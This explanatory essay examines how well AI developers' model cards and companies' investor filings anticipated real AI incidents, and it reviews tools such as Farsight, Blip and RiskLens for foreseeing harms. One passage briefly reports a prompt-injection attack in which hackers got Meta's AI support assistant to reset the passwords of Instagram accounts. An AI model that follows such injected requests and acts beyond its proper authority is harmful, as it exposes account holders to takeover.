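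The gap between 4% and 22% is large, but it compares overall proportions without matching warnings to incidents involving the same model. Suppose the developer of a face-swapping model writes nine warnings about blurred hair and poor lighting, and one that scammers could use the model in fake video calls. Then 10% of the warnings concern misuse. If scams later make up half the incidents, the developer will seem to have badly underestimated them, even though that one warning covered them all. Rao and colleagues also counted every copy of a warning, so a warning in a widely copied model card counts more than one written for a single model.

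The incidents often involve products that have no model card on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. Most come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a family that lost its savings to a fake video than about a speech model that does slightly worse with one dialect. This probably explains some of the gap between developers' warnings and recorded incidents.

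The wording of the warnings is better evidence that developers neglect misuse. Developers can be precise about technical faults, for example that a model has trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). But one developer of a model that makes videos listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". This might refer to fraud, political deepfakes or fake dating profiles, and it is too vague to help anyone prevent them. OpenAI's 2019 list for GPT-2 was also broad, but it at least named impersonation and spam.

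Researchers focused on social and economic harms far more than developers did. These harms made up 18% of the researchers' lists but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this focus as forward-looking, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if the researchers were warning of harms that will never happen.

### Warnings to investors

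Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have a stronger reason to write proper warnings, because they must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and may be liable if they mislead investors. The November 2026 study by Allmendinger and colleagues compares each incident with what the same company had written, which is another advantage over the model card study.

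Researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. AI models labelled each incident and each relevant passage in the filings with one of 24 types of risk. A human coder who checked samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages mostly agreed with the labels. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the incident's type of risk appeared in neither the earlier nor the later filings.

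Of the system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security holes, 67% were of a type that the filings covered. The same was true of only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include damage to the supply of information, to democracy or to the distribution of power. In 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, mentioned no risk of that type.

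These figures slightly overstate how well the companies foresaw risks, because they include risks that a company disclosed only after the incident. If only earlier disclosures are counted, the shares are 62% for system failures and 1% for social system harms.

The 62% match rate is also weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because a company that lists many types of risk will match many incidents by luck. To test this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types among each company's incidents in the same year and matched them again. After shuffling, 54% of system failures still had a matching disclosure. For social system harms, 29% matched after shuffling, compared with 1% in the real data, so luck can't explain why companies leave them out.

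### How vagueness changes the score

Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with looser matching, first using 7 broad risk groups instead of 24 types, then counting any mention of AI harm as a match.

| What had to match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| One of 7 groups | 42% | 33% | 58% |
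| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

Every row uses the same company filings. The results for social system harms improve so much in the second row because each broad group combines these harms with topics companies do write about. For instance, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts in that row as a warning about damage to the press.

Fewer incidents count as disclosed under a stricter standard. Two AI models reviewed 94 incidents that counted as disclosed under the 24 types, and compared each one with the passage from the company's disclosure. One model judged that 46 of the passages described the harm for the same kind of system, and the other judged that 51 did. These included Tesla's statement that it expected its vehicles to be involved in further fatal accidents. Most of the passages that did not meet this standard were general. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms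 may be flawed" had counted as a warning that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

If the sample is typical, companies had given a specific warning before roughly 22–24% of all the incidents. The figure rises to 45% if a warning only has to match the incident's type, out of 24 types, and to 71% if any mention of AI harm counts. The same companies can therefore look like poor or fairly good forecasters, so a figure for foresight means little unless the researcher explains how specific a warning had to be.

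Govers and colleagues instructed their AI brainstorming tool to avoid vague answers. It must describe how a risk arises, so it should answer "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality", which an engineer could quickly test, rather than "Creates bias in the system".

Companies seem to have improved quickly, missing 68% of incidents in 2022 and 26% in the first half of 2026. They also began to write much more about AI after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at that company in the previous year. Companies may have thought harder about their products, or their lawyers may have noticed what other companies were writing. The study doesn't count false alarms, so a company could get a perfect score by listing all 24 types of risk.

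A correct warning may not prevent the harm it describes. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about "prompt injection", in which someone words a message to make an AI system misbehave. In April hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts, including the former Obama White House account. Meta did not specifically mention the incident in its next filing.

### What the filings leave out

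Companies write filings for investors, so a missing warning doesn't show that nobody at the company had thought of the harm. An employee may have described it in a memo, and a lawyer may have judged it too small to affect the share price, as almost any single incident would be at Alphabet. When a filing omits a risk, Allmendinger and colleagues treat the risk as undisclosed, but don't take the omission as proof that the company broke the law.

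The study also provides less evidence about misuse than its size suggests. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that the researchers could match, largely because many accounts of scams and deepfakes don't name the company whose AI the culprit used. The study also leaves out private companies. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but OpenAI filed no such reports. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

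Within these limits, the pattern fits the explanation that companies warn about harms they expect to pay for. For example, companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, and in most of them a user or outsider had misused the system, such as by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The victims lost money, but Section 230 largely shields Facebook and other platforms from their claims.

### What software creators say

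Interviews may partly explain why developers look no further. For *Security and Privacy Software Creators' Perspectives on Unintended Consequences*, Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2024) spoke to 14 people who make products such as secure messengers, password managers and privacy browsers. These people's concern for protecting users might make them unusually alert to misuse.

Most of the developers had no formal process for anticipating harm and relied on users to report problems, which can be dangerous in their field. For example, the makers of an app that detects stalkerware (software for secretly monitoring someone's phone) received many complaints after releasing a feature that gave warnings. In some cases the warnings may have alerted the abuser.

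Good intentions sometimes made developers less watchful. One VPN developer, when asked whether downloading his company's product could have negative consequences, answered, "No, no, no, not at all," because the aim was to protect people. Another developer, who worked on a secure messenger, knew that people in Turkey had gone to prison for a time merely for having such an app.

Others had already foreseen a problem and were going ahead, so better prediction would not have helped. The chief executive of a password manager company planned to let managers see which websites their employees logged in to, and said this might be misused for surveillance. An engineer at a browser company said her team lacked "organizational buy-in to stop a feature from rolling out" over an ethical risk.

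In one interview study, participants at first had a narrow view of possible consequences. When the interviewers asked about particular topics, taken from nine existing checklists, participants thought of many consequences they had not considered before. The group was small and mostly from the United States and Europe, and they were answering questions rather than designing a product. But the result suggests that some developers miss harms because nobody asks them about the right subject, and software could help with that.

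### Tools that help developers look further

Researchers have built several tools to help developers anticipate harm. AHA! uses a language model or paid contributors to write examples of harm for each group of people that a planned system might affect. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes these examples as vignettes, or short fictional stories. For software that ranks job applicants, a vignette might describe a woman whose application nobody reads because she took three years off to look after her father.

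While a developer writes instructions for an AI feature, *Farsight* compares the text with news reports of past incidents and displays the most similar ones. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the feature, whom it could affect and how it could hurt them. The developer can edit these suggestions.

*Blip* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) covers digital technology in general. The researchers used a language model to search 42,405 articles from four technology publications for undesirable consequences of social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. The model then summarised the roughly 2,600 articles that remained in a few sentences each. Users can browse the summaries by topic, such as health or politics. The researchers checked 50 summaries and found 42 accurate.

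The newest tool, from November 2026, is meant to find past incidents relevant to a new product. For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) collected 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 AI products. Their software describes each incident and product by features such as the type of technology, the field it is used in and the intended users. It scores every incident by how many features it shares with the new product and how similar the two descriptions are. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, with a made-up scenario for how something similar could happen with the new product and suggestions for preventing it.

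For an email marketing service, RiskLens found a case in which researchers got ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the descriptions returned one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose RiskLens's result in 86% of 246 comparisons. However, GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the test partly measures whether GPT-4o's judgments match its earlier ratings. A human judge agreed with GPT-4o on 43 of 50 comparisons, which makes this less of a concern.

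The studies with users measured different things:

| Tool | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 42 people who build AI prototypes | Harms listed before and after, and raters' opinions of their likelihood and severity |
| Blip | 9 computer science researchers, then 6 others | Consequences listed from memory, from a web search and with Blip, then articles saved as relevant to a project |
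| RiskLens | 21 people familiar with AI | Participants' ratings of their own plans for assessing risk, before and after |

The nine people in the first Blip study listed an average of 6.11 consequences from memory, another 3.88 by searching the web, and another 7.00 with Blip. Participants always used Blip last, after they had listed the obvious consequences, which makes the last figure more impressive. But they could copy consequences straight from the screen. The study shows that people find known problems faster with Blip than with a search engine, but it doesn't show that they became better at predicting new ones. The Farsight study gives stronger evidence of improved prediction, because its participants did better on a final task without the tool.

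Participants in the RiskLens study rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including clarity, rigour and confidence. The study had no comparison group or independent judge, so almost any two hours spent thinking about risk could have produced the same result. Participants may also have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

No study has shown that any of these tools prevented a harm. The researchers did not follow any product after its release, and a harm that three raters consider likely may never occur. Raters also disagree with each other. One Farsight participant worried that an email summariser could leak data from other people's messages, and three raters scored its likelihood as 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

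Tang and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. Their first collection ends in October 2024, and their second contains 1,688 incidents from the next 20 months. They could take well-known products from the first collection, have RiskLens choose five older incidents for each, and count how often the product later did or did not have a similar problem. This would measure how well RiskLens predicts problems, but measuring whether it helps prevent them would require a trial in which some teams used the tool and others did not.

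### ChatGPT conversations in Google's results

A small case from 2025 shows the uses and limits of searching for precedents. ChatGPT users could share a conversation by creating a link to it. OpenAI then added a checkbox that made the shared conversation "discoverable", with a note that it could appear in web searches, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. A conversation became searchable only if the user chose to share it and then ticked the box.

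Fast Company reporters found nearly 4,500 of these conversations through Google. OpenAI did not attach users' names, but people had typed details that could identify them. CPO Magazine reports that some clearly had not meant to make their conversations public. OpenAI first said the label was "sufficiently clear", according to Fortune (2025). On 31 July, OpenAI removed the option, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident.

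OpenAI had evidently thought about accidental sharing, since it made sharing require two steps, but it misjudged how well people would understand the second step.

A search for incidents with similar technology would probably have returned the wrong kind of incident for ChatGPT's checkbox. For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. Although that incident looks very similar to the checkbox case, it concerns unauthorised access. Engineers guided by it would have checked who could open a conversation and missed the problem, because OpenAI's software was working as designed.

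A more useful search would leave out the technology and describe what happens to the user, such as making private information public without realising it. That search should return Google Buzz, a social network that Google added to its email service, Gmail, on 9 February 2010. Buzz automatically created public lists of the people each user emailed most. These could include ex-spouses, doctors and recruiters, as Tessler reported in *Google reaches privacy settlement with FTC* (2011). Google soon switched to suggesting contacts instead, and later paid $8.5 million to settle a lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Google Buzz Privacy Complaint Settled with FTC*. Its settlement with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, required independent privacy audits for 20 years.

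Hunton's *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz* explains that Buzz had privacy controls, but the FTC complained that users found them confusing and hard to locate. People may not understand a privacy control just because it exists. That lesson applies to ChatGPT too, although an engineer at OpenAI could fairly have objected that Buzz published people's contacts without asking, while ChatGPT asked twice. A better precedent would be a case in which people had turned on a setting themselves and still misunderstood it.

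OpenAI could have tested whether users understood the feature by asking 30 people to share a conversation, then asking those who ticked the box who they thought could read it. If one in ten users misunderstood, and all 30 people ticked the box, the test would have had a 96% chance of including at least one person who misunderstood (1 − 0.9³⁰). Showing users how their conversation would look in Google's results before they confirmed might have prevented most of the mistakes.

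Of the tools above, Blip seems the most likely to contain Buzz, because it includes old articles about social media. Buzz falls outside the scope of an AI incident database. But a developer who browsed Blip's articles on chatbots would not find Buzz there, so even a good collection helps only if the developer looks under the right heading.

Choosing Buzz as a precedent is also much easier for someone who knows the outcome. Before the launch, a search might have returned fifty privacy failures, each suggesting a different test. Researchers could test whether precedents help by describing the checkbox to developers who had never heard of the case, letting half of them search for past incidents, and comparing the problems each half predicted.

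### Harms without a precedent

One objection to all these tools is that past incidents can reveal only harms that have happened before. Tools that start from incidents also offer little help with a new kind of product. In Tang and colleagues' collection, AI agents that act by themselves made up 1% of the products up to October 2024 and 18% of those added afterwards, so many developers are now building a kind of product with only a short history of recorded failures.

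The objection is correct, but repeats are common. In 98% of cases where a company first told investors about a type of AI risk, another company had had an incident of that type in the previous year. The types are broad, so this partly reflects the vagueness described above. But most of the harms in the earlier cases also had fairly close precedents. People had harassed each other on Twitter before the retweet button, hidden trackers in bags before AirTag, and used AI to undress women in photos before Grok did it in public. A tool that found only repeats could still have helped those companies.

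Someone has to imagine the harms that really are new. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) have people read vignettes about a biased hiring or medical system and choose the harms that might follow. This can be done before the system exists, but it records which harms seem plausible, not how likely they are.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the probability of imagined catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI. The proposal addresses people's tendency to infer future risks only from past ones, which the paper calls the Lucretius problem. One group writes detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers then combine the estimates, and the groups repeat the process as they learn more.

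Insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, amount of explosive and wind direction, because without these details an insurer can't work out which of its customers would claim.

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model. If *N* is the number of events in a period and *Z* is the loss from each one, the total loss is

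X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

When the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many events occur, the expected total loss is the expected number of events times the average loss. An estimate based only on past events leaves out everything that hasn't happened yet, so it tends to be too low.

Suppose the bank with the payment app has about ten cases of fraud a year through its notes field, costing $20,000 each, for an expected loss of $200,000 a year. A scenario writer imagines a fault that publishes every customer's notes. Underwriters estimate that this has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cause $50 million in damage, which adds $500,000 to the expected annual loss. If the bank planned only from its own history, it would account for less than a third of the $700,000 total.

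Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, and each added detail makes the exact scenario less likely. Separate estimates could also reassure people if a frightening scenario turned out to require ten unlikely steps.

Harm from an unprecedented disaster is hard to estimate because underwriters have no past cases to learn from, whereas they can price car insurance using data from millions of accidents. If the chance of the bank's leak were 0.1% instead of 1%, the leak would add only $50,000 to the expected loss, and the bank might reasonably ignore it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their process can't remove this uncertainty, and so far they have supported the process with a formal model, not a trial. A company could run a small trial by having one group write scenarios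 for its next ten features, asking underwriters to estimate how many complaints each feature would cause, and comparing the estimates with the complaints it received a year later.
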